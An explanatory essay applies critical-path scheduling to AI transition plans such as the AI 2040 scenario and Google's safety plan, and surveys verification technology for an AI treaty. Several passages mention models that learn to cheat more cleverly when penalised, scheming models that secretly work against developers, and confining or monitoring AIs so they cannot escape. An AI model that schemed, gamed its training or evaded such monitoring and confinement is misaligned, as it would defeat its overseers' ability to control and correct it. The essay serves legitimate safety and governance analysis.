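# Critical-path analysis of AI transition plans: which steps must come first, and what fails when time runs short

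## How a plan for advanced AI can run out of time

Critical-path analysis is a method for planning work with many steps, some of which cannot begin until others end. Engineers developed it in the late 1950s to schedule work on chemical plants and missiles. Planners use it to find out how soon the whole job can be finished and which steps determine that date. The method also suits newer plans for getting safely through the arrival of AI systems that match and then surpass people.

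A transition plan is a published proposal for the steps that developers and governments should take as AI approaches and passes human ability. The most elaborate is probably *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters. *AI 2040* presents the scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, from 2030 to 2040.

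Other proposals are narrower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of an example treaty that would hold superintelligence back until developers can build it safely. The paper accepts that the United States would give up its technological lead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers pass each capability threshold only after showing that sufficient safeguards are in place. Paul Christiano, until recently head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, goes further. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to brake when it matters more.

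In his newsletter essay *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi argues that most AI companies have not worked out who will stay in charge once AI surpasses people. If he is right about a given company, critical-path analysis can't help it much yet, because the company has no clear steps to put in order.

### The safeguards and what they wait for

Three kinds of safeguard, or protective measure, recur in transition plans: an agreement between rival states that keeps any of them from racing ahead, a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), and a site that thieves and spies cannot easily enter. Each depends on something else happening first.

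An agreement between states that distrust each other has to wait for verification, a way to check that each party keeps its promises without relying on its word. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario who speaks only for himself, estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres is one to two years from being ready.

A safety case may rest on the claim that a model is aligned, meaning that it has the aims its developers intended. Such a case has to wait for interpretability, which is the set of methods for finding out what a model computes internally. Behaviour alone is weak evidence of alignment, because when developers penalise models for cheating, Christiano points out, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

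Sensitive research has to wait for secure facilities because it produces things worth stealing, above all a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests a law requiring companies to fix their vulnerability to such theft before they train more powerful models.

### The longest chain

Cleaning a kitchen is a simple example of the logic. *Graph Theoretic Algorithms for the Ground Based Strategic Deterrent Program* (Snyder, Johnson and colleagues, 2021), a RAND study of missile schedules, notes that people clean the counters before mopping the floor. Otherwise, crumbs from the counters would mean mopping twice. Suppose a couple expect guests for dinner in the kitchen. One of them wipes the counters, mops, and waits for the floor to dry, while the other irons a tablecloth in the next room.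 They lay the table once the floor is dry and the cloth is ready. The durations below are illustrative.

| Step | Predecessor | Minutes | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the counters | none | 20 | 0 |
| Mop the floor | wiping | 15 | 0 |
| Let the floor dry | mopping | 30 | 0 |
| Iron the tablecloth | none | 25 | 40 |
| Lay the table | drying and ironing | 10 | 0 |

A predecessor is a step that must end before another can start, or before anyone can rely on the other step's result. Wiping is the predecessor of mopping, and laying the table has two predecessors. The critical path is the longest chain of dependent steps, and it sets how soon the whole plan can be finished. Here it runs through wiping, mopping, drying and laying the table, and takes 75 minutes. The chain through ironing takes only 35.

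Slack is how late a step can run without delaying the end of the plan. The cloth is ready at minute 25 and nobody needs it until minute 65, so the ironing has 40 minutes of slack, and ironing faster would not make the meal any earlier. A fan that dries the floor in ten minutes brings the end forward from minute 75 to minute 55, but it also cuts the slack on the ironing to 20 minutes. In larger projects, as planners shorten the longest chain, other chains catch up with it and become critical too.

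Critical-path analysis has two origins. Kelley and Walker began developing one version in early 1957 for construction work at the chemical company DuPont, and presented it in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959). The US Navy began its own version, PERT, in January 1958 for the Polaris submarine missile. According to *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989), the Navy's team coined the name "critical path" for what the DuPont project had called the main chain.

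The first live test at DuPont suggests how much the longest chain can matter. Six engineers broke the construction of a $10 million chemical plant into 393 jobs and linked them. Only about a tenth of the jobs were critical. Of the 156 deliveries the builders were waiting for, seven were critical, and the company's ordinary scheduling group had left three of those off its own critical list. Kelley and Walker calculated that the company could finish two months sooner at no extra cost, and a further two months sooner for one per cent more in variable direct cost. They guessed that a manager who had to save the same four months without the diagram would have hurried everything, at many times that price. These savings were only calculated, because DuPont did not run the site on the team's schedules. The three missing deliveries are perhaps the more telling result, because experienced people misjudged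 which items would hold up a kind of project they knew well.

Before PERT, the U.S. Navy office in charge of the Polaris missile graded each subsystem in phrases such as "good shape" or "minor weakness". The Navy's *Program Evaluation Research Task, Summary Report, Phase 1* (1958) describes how a slip in a small event could look harmless within its own subsystem and still foreshadow a slip in one of the programme's most important events, because the charts did not link events to one another. Transition plans run a similar risk. The AI Futures Project treats verification, security, transparency and alignment in separate supplements, alongside a year-by-year narrative. The narrative puts events in order, but order alone does not show which events could slip a year without harm.

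Drawing the links between steps helps only if the planner finds all of them. *Common Barriers to a Valid Critical Path*, by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, warns that a schedule with missing steps or dependencies produces a false critical path. Its example is a computer programme at the US immigration service, where one of the underlying schedules had missing or dangling links on more than 60 per cent of its remaining activities. Managers tracked hand-picked key activities instead, and the auditors judged that they would have difficulty predicting when the programme would end. The critical-path calculation works as well for nine steps as for the 1,600 jobs in the largest diagrams of the 1950s, but it includes only the dependencies the planner has listed.

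### A deadline that the planner does not set

An ordinary project that runs late is still delivered, but the owner pays for the delay. Kelley and Walker list the usual costs as overhead, penalties and sales lost in a rising market. A manager can weigh these against the cost of hurrying and pick a date. In the U.S. Navy report on PERT, too, the first remedy for an infeasible schedule was to move the final date if the programme allowed it. The planners in its worked example move the date from week 82 to week 90.

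The arrival of a given AI capability, rather than the planner, sets the deadline by which a transition plan's safeguards must work. Suppose a model worth stealing exists in March and the secure site opens in June. The site cannot protect the model before then, and a thief who copied the weights in April still has them. A safeguard that arrives after its deadline may therefore protect nothing, although in this example the site will still guard the next model unless the stolen one has already done the damage.

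An agreement may also be less effective if it starts late. In a discussion under *additional research for plan a*, a member of the AI Futures Project writes that covert AI projects become much more worrying if the deal begins deep into an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The scenario starts the deal a year before AI reaches that stage, and he would prefer to start even earlier. But he also expects governments to be readier for drastic measures later, once AI has larger effects. The agreement depends on political will, which may come too late for the agreement to work.

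People can move the deadline to some extent, which complicates the comparison with ordinary projects. An agreement that slows AI development postpones the deadline for every other safeguard, which is the purpose of the ten years in *AI 2040*. A late agreement therefore weakens a plan in two ways, because the plan loses both the agreement's own protection and the time it would have given for interpretability and for building secure sites. A single company has much less power over the date, since a pause delays its own next model but not its rivals'. OpenAI reports that in September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

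Even a successful agreement replaces one deadline with a later one that planners also do not control. According to Astral Codex Ten, a state might hide about 1.5 per cent of its AI chips from inspectors under Plan A, and the forecasters think a secret project using those chips would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Treaties can also collapse sooner, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years by the same account.

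Both how long the chains will take and when the capability will arrive are uncertain. The chains consist largely of research, and the U.S. Navy team gave three reasons in 1958 why research is hard to schedule. Intellectual work is harder to measure than physical work, a pioneering project has little past experience to draw on, and unpredictable results force frequent changes of plan. No one can look up how long it will take to learn to read a neural network's aims, the way a builder can look up how long concrete takes to set.

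### Where chains break

These features of transition plans suggest that when time shrinks, chains break at their slowest step, and the later safeguards fail with it. In the kitchen example, if the guests arrive at minute 60, the floor is still wet and the table is bare. Every step on the critical path has a slack of minus 15 minutes against that deadline, so the couple could not have finished in time even without delays. The guests interrupt the drying, the slowest step, and the table cannot be laid as a result. The ironed cloth, ready since minute 25, goes unused.

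But the claim does not follow from the arithmetic. If the guests arrive at minute 70 instead, the floor is dry and only the table is missing, a ten-minute job, even though drying took the most time. The couple could also have served dinner in the living room. Plan A contains a similar substitute. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the safety case for AIs at the level of top human experts rests on control, which means keeping them in guarded data centres they could not escape. A delay in alignment research would not stop that stage of the plan, but it would stop the next one, since nobody involved expects such confinement to hold a superintelligence. Whether a late step causes later safeguards to fail depends on whether anything can substitute for it, and for how long.

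Several safeguards can also fail at once without forming a single chain.

- One follows another: if verification does not work, the agreement that needs it has nothing to rest on, however willing the diplomats are.
- They share a predecessor: in Plan A the same guarded data centres hold the chips that foreign inspectors audit and the AIs that the safety case keeps confined, so late construction would undo both.
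- They share only a deadline: interpretability and secure sites can each run late for reasons of their own, and both are then missing on the same day.

Speeding up a step helps every safeguard that depends on it. But if two safeguards share only a deadline, spending money on one doesn't make the other ready any sooner, and the plan needs both. Snyder and colleagues found that each additional parallel chain of steps raises the likelihood that at least one goes badly. If three independent chains each had an 80 per cent chance of being ready in time (an illustrative figure), all three would be ready only about half the time.

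## Listing a plan's steps and which must come first

The steps and their order were obvious in the kitchen example, but in a published transition plan the steps are usually scattered through a narrative, a list of policies or a research agenda. Before calculating anything, a planner has to turn the text into a dependency graph, a diagram in which each box is a step and each arrow runs from a predecessor to the step that depends on it.

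It is usually safer to draw the graph backwards, starting from the things that must exist on the day the plan has to work. The planner lists what each of them needs, then what each of those needs in turn, until the list reaches steps that somebody could begin today. People who start from the present tend to list the work already under way and may overlook a step that nobody has begun.

The end product needs to be chosen carefully because it determines which steps the graph includes. Plan A, the scenario in *AI 2040*, depends on an agreement between the United States and China, but the agreement mainly provides time for other work. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the scenario, describe a cautious decade for solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the whole process reversible. A graph that ended when the agreement was signed would omit the research planned for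 that decade.

### Steps with a visible end

A step belongs in the graph only if an outsider could tell when it ends. "Improve security" and "do alignment research" never end. Schedulers call such work level of effort, because it lasts as long as the work it supports. GAO gives the example of a house schedule with one long activity for the general contractor's project management. Once a scheduler links that activity to later steps, it seems to determine how long the framing takes, although the carpenters' work does. Adding carpenters would then not bring forward the date on the schedule.

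A vague step can be fixed by naming the result it should produce. "Develop interpretability" could become "outside reviewers receive a model in which its developers have planted a hidden aim, and find the aim from the model's internals." "Build trust in the monitoring devices" could become "each government's engineers have tried to fool the devices and failed." Naming results also exposes disagreements early, because two people who both want better interpretability may not accept the same test.

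### Working backwards from Plan A's agreement

The two governments in Plan A do not trust each other, so their agreement has to hold even if each side tries as hard as it can to cheat. According to Astral Codex Ten, the governments must therefore jointly control the supply of new AI chips, share knowledge of where the existing chips are, and move all of them to data centres that both sides audit.

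To control new chips, the governments need the cooperation of the few companies that design them, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the few that manufacture them, such as TSMC in Taiwan. The governments would order these companies to deliver only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. To find existing chips, they need the makers' customer records, although most of the chips are in data centres too large to hide easily. Officials can tell when they have found them all by comparing their count with the number of chips the makers have sold. The audited data centres need inspectors with a right to enter and monitoring technology that nobody has finished developing.

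A planner can find the order of these steps by imagining each later step happening first. If officials counted the existing chips before they controlled the factories, the factories would go on selling and the count would soon be out of date. If they moved the chips into licensed data centres before the monitoring technology was ready, inspectors could count the machines but would know little about what the machines were computing. If the inspectors set out before the governments had agreed on anything, guards would turn them away.

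In a hard dependency, the later step is impossible without the earlier one, as with the inspectors at the gate. In a soft dependency, the later step is possible without the earlier one but weaker or riskier, as with the count that goes out of date. A planner short of time can override a soft dependency and accept the risk. Mistaking a soft dependency for a hard one makes the plan look longer than it has to be, while mistaking a hard one for a soft one produces a schedule nobody can follow.

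Plans often call every step essential, which blurs the distinction between steps that are necessary and steps that only reduce risk. For example, a developer might plan to catch a scheming model, one that secretly works against its developers, by monitoring the reasoning it writes out before it answers. As a second defence, the developer might confine the model as if it were hostile. The plan may list both defences as essential. But if the written reasoning is readable and faithful, monitoring alone might well catch the model, so leaving out the confinement would raise the risk without making disaster certain. When a planner writes "must", it helps to ask whether the alternative is impossible or only a risk the planner refuses to take.

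### Why one step waits for another

The cause of a dependency helps to show what could remove it. Some causes are technical. For example, nobody can test a device that does not exist, and money can at best make the device arrive sooner. Other causes are legal. Wiblin suggests a law that would make companies fix their vulnerability to theft before they train more powerful models. Engineering does not require that order, and a later legislature could repeal the law.

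Distrust between states is a third cause. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative point out that countries might refuse to bind their own companies unless they can see that rivals are behaving similarly. Two close allies could begin the same agreement on a promise alone. For the same reason, verification is a key part of the example treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose. Distrust also makes the verification step harder to finish. The Oxford researchers add that an ideal scheme would show compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. A verification device that works in the laboratory could therefore still be useless, because a government that thinks it leaks secrets will not let it in.

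Dependencies caused by shared staff or suppliers are perhaps the easiest to overlook, because the steps are otherwise unrelated. If one person had to prepare the kitchen alone, she couldn't iron the tablecloth until she had finished mopping, although ironing doesn't require a clean floor. She could iron while the floor dried and still finish at minute 75, but the ironing would have five minutes of slack instead of 40. Plan A needs inspectors in chip factories and data centres at the same time. If few people know enough about AI hardware to do either job, staffing one step leaves fewer people for the other, and training more inspectors becomes a separate step.

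### Arrows that run in a circle

Plan A relies on AIs as able as top human experts to do most of the alignment research. But people can rely on that research only if those AIs are already fairly trustworthy, which is what the research is supposed to achieve. Astral Codex Ten describes this as a sort of bootstraps problem. In a dependency graph it is a loop, and the critical path can't be calculated because each step in the loop waits for the others and none can start.

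A loop often means that one box contains several different things. Plan A removes its loop by splitting the box marked "alignment" into several boxes in a row, each of which needs its own test. At first, guards and monitors confine the AIs, so the earliest work does not require aligned AIs. That work aims only to produce AIs that will do honest research instead of faking it. Those AIs then work on the harder problem of becoming trustworthy enough to hold ultimate powers of government, such as control over nuclear weapons. Superintelligence requires a still higher standard.

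This example also shows that a safeguard in a transition plan may have to wait for the capability that makes it urgent. Research by expert-level AIs has to fit into the window after those AIs exist and before something more dangerous arrives. Plan A's agreement is meant largely to lengthen that window.

The only extra time a company has without any agreement is its lead over competitors. Suppose it is six months ahead. It can prepare until its AIs greatly speed up research, then use them for safety work while guarding against scheming. Next it can pause and use most of the six months to make the AIs trustworthy enough to manage further development. It has to keep some of the lead in reserve, because the AIs that take over will also need time to proceed carefully. If the company pauses too early, it uses up its lead while its AIs are still too weak to help much with the research, but if it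 pauses too late, it may no longer be able to control them.

### The same goal with and without governments

Planners who want the same end products can draw very different graphs, because they make different assumptions about who will act. For example, a developer might expect AIs to replace its best researchers within two or three years and doubt that governments will react in time. Its minimum goals might be to prevent theft of its models' weights and to ensure that the first AI to substantially speed up alignment research is not scheming. Every step in its graph would then be something the company can do itself, such as building monitors, testing how well it can confine a model or tightening access to the weights.

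Someone who thinks governments could still act would instead start with demonstrations that convince officials of the danger, followed by closer public oversight, and then measures that curb the race between companies and improve their security. This sequence is probably longer, and several of its steps depend on politics, but it leads to safeguards that no company can provide alone, above all restraint by its competitors.

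GAO calls a step outside a project an external predecessor if it determines when a step inside the project can start. Government action is an external predecessor for nearly every company's plan. The company-only graph assumes that this action never comes, while Plan A assumes that it does. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario thinks it takes for granted that politicians will change their minds. According to the reader, the country's leaders would have to believe by 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy has to reflect relations with China, though many politicians see these as separate issues. If the reader is right, the graph needs a step before the negotiations in which leaders come to accept this view. It is hard to say what observable event would show that this step was complete.

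### Eight conditions in Google's plan

Some critics list the conditions a plan depends on instead of its steps. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* does this for Google's April 2025 safety plan, which the essay's author considers the best from any leading AI company. The essay lists eight conditions and concludes that the whole plan would fail if any one of them did. The author wrote it soon after Google's plan appeared, published it about a year later, and is unsure whether the companies' plans have changed since.

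The claim is that every condition must hold for the plan to succeed. One way to test this is to imagine each condition false in turn and see whether the plan could still work.

| Condition | What follows if it is false | In series? |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves fairly predictably, without large jumps | Google has less time to respond | Only through the next condition |
| Google has time to work out protections once stronger capabilities appear | The protections come too late | Yes |
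| Google or somebody else can tell which level of capability is dangerous | Stricter measures may start too late | Yes, unless Google sets the level very low |
| Tests bring out the dangerous capabilities a model has | Stricter measures may start too late | Yes, unless Google assumes the worst |
| Google can align the AI that does alignment research, or misalignment is easy enough to spot, or that AI does not need to be aligned | Google can turn to another of the three | Yes, but only if all three are false |
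| Google spends enough of its computing power on alignment | The research goes more slowly | Soft |
| An AI able to solve alignment does not itself threaten human survival | Google needs that AI to be aligned or well confined | Largely the same as the condition about aligning it |
| An AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment | The research does not succeed | Yes |

On this reading, five of the eight conditions are in series, which affects the odds. If, for illustration, each condition independently had a 90 per cent chance of being true, all eight would be true 43 per cent of the time, and the five 59 per cent of the time.

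The conditions are probably not independent, however. A sudden jump in capability would shorten the time to respond, make existing tests out of date and make the new AI harder to confine. Eight conditions that each hold 90 per cent of the time would all hold together 90 per cent of the time if their failures always coincided, but only 20 per cent of the time if they never did. The essay's author concedes in a footnote that the number of conditions is only a rough guide and that their joint probability is what counts.

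The essay also quotes a passage from Google's plan that weakens the essay's conclusion. Google describes two lines of defence, one to keep a model from pursuing the wrong goals and one to limit the harm if it does so anyway. An ordinary critical-path diagram cannot show such alternatives because each step waits for all its predecessors, so the planner has to draw a graph for each option and compare them. The essay recommends deliberately creating more such options, with actions that rely on different conditions.

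Whether an unmet condition defeats the plan also depends on what the plan is meant to produce. If no AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment, Google cannot build an aligned superintelligence this way. But its existing AIs would not become more dangerous, and it could stop there if its rivals did too. So the eight conditions are a fair warning about building superintelligence, but a weaker argument against the steps Google proposes for its next few models.

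Conditions also belong on a separate list from steps. Nobody can schedule whether a moderately capable AI can solve alignment, although somebody can schedule an early attempt to find out. Other conditions can be partly turned into steps. According to *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, Google's response to a sudden jump in AI capabilities currently amounts to pushing an alarm button. For that to work, the company would have to decide in advance who may push the button, when, and what happens next, because time will be short and the pressure not to push it will be strong. Google could make these decisions long before any jump occurs.

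### Checking the graph for gaps

Once the graph exists, GAO's checks for a valid critical path help to find errors in it. The path should run without unexplained breaks from the present to the end of the whole programme. An air traffic programme at the US aviation regulator, the FAA, worked in six-month releases and could produce a critical path only for one release at a time. In the release then under way, the auditors found seven activities with more than 1,300 working days of slack, about five years, which is implausible for six months of work. Slack that large usually means that somebody forgot to link the activity to the later steps that depend on it. The analysis also left out some work being done outside the release, so managers may not have known what effect a delay there would have.

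Google's plan is similarly limited. According to *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, it contains little about much more capable systems because Google proposes to work out how to handle them once it understands them better. This is understandable, since nobody knows much about such systems yet, but a safeguard for them that takes years to build will not appear in a graph that covers only the next few models.

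Planners should also look for dates imposed by hand. A step pinned to a date looks critical whatever feeds into it, and every pinned date produces its own critical sequence. GAO accepts such dates only as a temporary way to see how much slack remains before a milestone. *AI 2040* is written as a year-by-year story, so most of its steps have dates, and some of those dates exist only for the story. In the scenario, the intelligence explosion begins in 2040, soon after people hand ultimate powers of government to AIs. According to Astral Codex Ten, that timing is only for narrative flow, and if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure of alignment, people should give them until 2100. In a graph, the intelligence explosion should therefore come after the proof of alignment and have no fixed date.

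Another common fault is showing work as a gap between steps instead of listing it as a step. In GAO's house example, an inspection of the heating system takes one day and the paperwork after it takes two, but the schedule shows the paperwork only as a gap before the next step. A list of critical work would then include the inspection but not the paperwork, and managers would try to speed up the inspector when the delay came from the office. A transition plan could easily leave out the approval of a secure site or the outside review of a safety case in the same way.

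The most serious fault is a missing step. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how the AI Futures Project found one in its own work on *AI 2040*. The team was writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause before either has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. They realised that a robust agreement would be much more difficult without verification technology, much of which did not exist. They added a crash programme for verification earlier in the story and changed their policy priorities to match. They wrote "much more difficult", not impossible, so even they seem to regard this dependency as soft.

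*AI 2040* presents its proposal as a detailed story of how it might work in practice, which Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes as a way of testing the proposal's ideas. Writing the story helps expose missing steps, because the writer has to explain how each side knows that the other is complying, but it doesn't catch all of them. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the scenario contains no procedure for settling disputes between the governments, short of destroying each other's computing power. In the scenario's example from 2031, a Chinese company gets promising early results on AI that learns on the job from little data, and a frantic international conversation follows about whether to allow it. Agreeing on a procedure for such cases is a missing step that should come before the treaty. The dependency is soft, since governments could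 sign without a procedure, but they would then have to invent the rules during their first serious dispute.

### A network of nine steps

The network below joins the three chains that recur in transition plans: verification before an agreement, interpretability before a safety case that rests on alignment, and a secure site before sensitive research. It is much simpler than any real plan, and it ends with a developer's decision to build its next, more capable system.

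| Step | Predecessor | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Develop verification devices | none | prototypes can show what a data centre is computing |
| Test the devices jointly | developing the devices | engineers from both states have tried to fool the devices and failed |
| Negotiate the agreement | developing the devices | both governments have signed |
| Install the devices | joint testing and the agreement | inspectors receive readings from every declared data centre |
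| Design and order the secure site | none | the developer has signed the contracts |
| Build and accredit the site | design and orders | an outside authority has approved the site |
| Move sensitive research in | the accredited site | no copy of the research remains elsewhere |
| Develop interpretability methods | none | reviewers can find aims that testers have planted in a model |
| Write and review the safety case | interpretability methods and the research moved in | outside reviewers accept the case |
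| *End point: decide to build the next system* | the installed devices and the reviewed safety case | |

Three of the steps have no predecessor, so different teams could begin all three today. The chain that starts with the verification devices joins the other two only at the final decision. The other two meet earlier because the safety case depends on the site. A safety case covers a model that its developers control and monitor, and it means little if thieves may already have copied the weights and removed the model's protections. A late site therefore delays the safety case even when the interpretability methods are ready.

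The hard dependencies are mostly technical. Engineers cannot test a device before developing it or build a site before someone designs it, and a safety case that relies on alignment needs methods that can show alignment. The dependency between the agreement and the installation is legal, because foreign inspectors have no right to enter a data centre until a treaty grants it.

The other dependencies are soft. Diplomats can start talking before the devices work, but they won't know which promises they will be able to check. Technicians could install the devices without joint tests, but neither state would then have much reason to believe the readings. A developer can move its research into an unfinished site, or have its safety case reviewed before the move, if it accepts a greater risk of theft. The table leaves out shared staff. If the same hardware security specialists had to work on both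 the devices and the site, two of the three starting steps would compete for them.

The two dependencies that lead to the final decision are also soft, because a developer with enough chips could build the next system without an agreement or a safety case. Unlike a couple waiting for a floor to dry, the developer has to wait only as long as a law, a treaty or its own rules require, and a company can waive a rule it wrote itself.

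## Verification technology before an international agreement

In the nine-step network, the chain of steps that leads to a working agreement starts with devices that can show what a data centre is computing. The wait for these devices depends on what governments want to check and how much of their own work they are willing to show a rival.

### What each government would want to know

A government that had signed a limit on AI development would want to know whether the other side had hidden any data centres, whether anyone was training a model larger than the limit allowed, and whether the chips in declared data centres were doing what their owners said. The last is the hardest to find out, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one (inference), and the data centre looks much the same either way.

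Most verification proposals focus on chips because data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, are easy to copy. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) points out that large AI projects need a lot of physical hardware, that states can control who gets it, and that inspectors can measure how much computing it does.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) sorts possible agreements by how well states could check them. States could already check an agreement to pool resources for a common project. They could not yet check rules about what data centres compute, but the researchers think states could do so after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, five years would improve the prospects only from "very limited" to "limited".

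These judgements rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The researchers assume that developers can spread a training run over many small data centres at little cost, and that better algorithms will quickly get more out of each chip. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover too. If any of these assumptions is wrong, verification becomes easier.

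### Finding the chips

A government can begin monitoring a rival's AI development without the rival's permission. Satellites photograph large building sites, and energy data show where much new electricity is going. States can already use these methods to test whether a rival's declarations are complete. But a photograph of a roof does not show what the chips underneath are computing, and a small site is easy to miss. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

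Plan A relies on chip accounting, which compares sales records with a physical count of chips. Once the totals match, cameras make sure that no chip leaves its data centre unnoticed, and inspectors at the factories add each new chip to the list. The customer records and cameras already exist, but nobody has yet carried out this kind of accounting across two rival states.

Plan A's forecasters expect 1.5 per cent of chips to stay hidden, but *additional research for plan a* reports that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. If the list covers only specialised AI chips, it will also miss the most powerful consumer graphics chips, which Harack and colleagues note are nearly as capable.

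A chip could also report its own location by exchanging signals with servers around the world. The delays would show roughly how far the chip was from each server, which would spare governments some inspections. But the chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and an attacker who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be anywhere. Engineers would first have to make chips much harder to tamper with.

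### Inspectors

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras immediately if governments let them in. MIRI's *Summary*, which restated the findings in March 2026, adds that inspectors could look for signs of tampering and audit a site's security.

The cost of inspections does not seem prohibitive. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) roughly estimates that, if rules covered only large-scale AI development in data centres, direct inspection costs, including interruptions to work, would be similar to or lower than those states already accept to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Recruiting inspectors may be harder because of the gap in pay. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000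 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

To learn what the chips are computing, inspectors would also have to read code and logs or question staff, which would expose what companies and governments want to keep secret. Scher and Thiergart stress that this kind of access can often replace technology that is not ready. Governments can therefore reach an agreement sooner if they allow this access instead of waiting for the devices. Most of the disagreement about this chain is over which option they would choose.

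### Devices on chips and cables

Some leading AI chips can already prove to an outsider that they are genuine and have the latest security updates, as *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains. A related feature, confidential computing, lets the outsider check which code is running without seeing the data. Secure sites need these features too. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, which in this case would have the chips in its own buildings.

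Building new monitoring functions into AI chips would probably take longest. According to Harack and colleagues, it might need the active help of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the new chips would then need several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's stock. The chips would also be hard to trust, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it.

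Devices beside the chips avoid some of these difficulties. One proposal is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. Another proposal is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. They could still exchange text with users, but they could not efficiently exchange the much larger updates needed for a training run spread over many groups. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would be enough for this, and inspectors would not need to see any code, though they would need to make sure nobody added a cable.

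Much of the recent work concerns network taps, which record what passes through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every wire that carries information between a group of AI chips and the outside world. Each tap calculates a hash, a short string that changes if the data change and cannot be used to reconstruct them. If American officials were checking a Chinese laboratory, they would receive only the hashes, while the laboratory kept the data. The officials would later pick some hashes, and the laboratory would have to send the matching data to a protected facility for checking. It could not substitute harmless data, because the hash would no longer match.

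A random check of this kind can catch a large violation while examining little of the work. As an illustration, suppose officials check one job in every hundred. If a forbidden training run consists of 500 jobs, the chance that they miss all of them is about 0.7 per cent (0.99 to the power of 500). If the laboratory could fit the run into 50 jobs, the chance would be about 60 per cent. Both figures assume that the taps cover every cable and that anyone who checks a forbidden job will recognise it.

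The taps must satisfy both sides. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya suggests keeping them simple enough for people to inspect physically and leaving complicated analysis to other machines. The laboratory could also watch everything that leaves a tap to make sure it isn't a spying device. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar design, which needs no chip that both sides trust. It does need guards and inspections to ensure that workers have installed and wired the devices correctly, because the hashes are worthless if someone can run an extra cable around the tap.

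By 2026, developers of verification technology were running pilots. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the hardware company's pilot, which combines network taps with a system for re-running declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The company is also working on ways to analyse power use and to wipe a chip's memory. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed in a research cluster, where it tests such mechanisms against deliberate attacks.

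*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people from companies, universities, think tanks and charities met for several days to plan the next steps. According to Cankaya, they mostly agreed on a minimum product consisting of devices that technicians can add to existing data centres and a separate group of computers to check the declared work. A working rack is still a long way from a system that can verify a data centre with tens of thousands of chips, whose owner may be trying to cheat.

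### A data centre that both sides trust

The taps only show that the laboratory has handed over the right data. Someone still has to examine the data without learning the laboratory's secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties to an agreement build, maintain and guard together. The laboratory sends its data there in encrypted form. The centre's computers check whether the data match the earlier hashes, run tests that both sides have accepted, and report only whether the work complied with the rules.

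A data centre that rival governments both trust is still an idea. Harack and colleagues list a roadmap towards one among their research needs, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The problem is how a government could trust machines that its rival helped to choose. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* suggests repeating the calculations and cross-checking the results, so that a government could rely on the comparison even if it distrusted some of the machines.

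The neutral data centre also creates a circular dependency, because the parties to an agreement are supposed to build it but may not want to sign until it works. Two separate agreements would solve this, with a modest first one to build and test the facility and a second one to limit AI. Joint testing of the devices in the nine-step network also needs an earlier agreement, since engineers from two rival states will not attack each other's equipment in the same laboratory unless their governments have arranged it.

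| Method | Readiness | Published time estimate | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and energy data | In use | None needed | What the chips compute |
| Inspectors who count chips | Possible now | Immediate, given access (Scher and Thiergart) | What the chips compute |
| Confidential computing | Already on some leading chips | Potentially rapid rollout (Harack and colleagues) | Attacks by a state that holds the chips |
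| Secure processor added to a chip | Design | Under two years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart) | Chips without the processor |
| Network taps and similar devices | Pilots | As little as several months for devices off the chip (Harack and colleagues) | Cables without a tap |
| New functions inside chips | Idea | Several years (Harack and colleagues) | Older chips |
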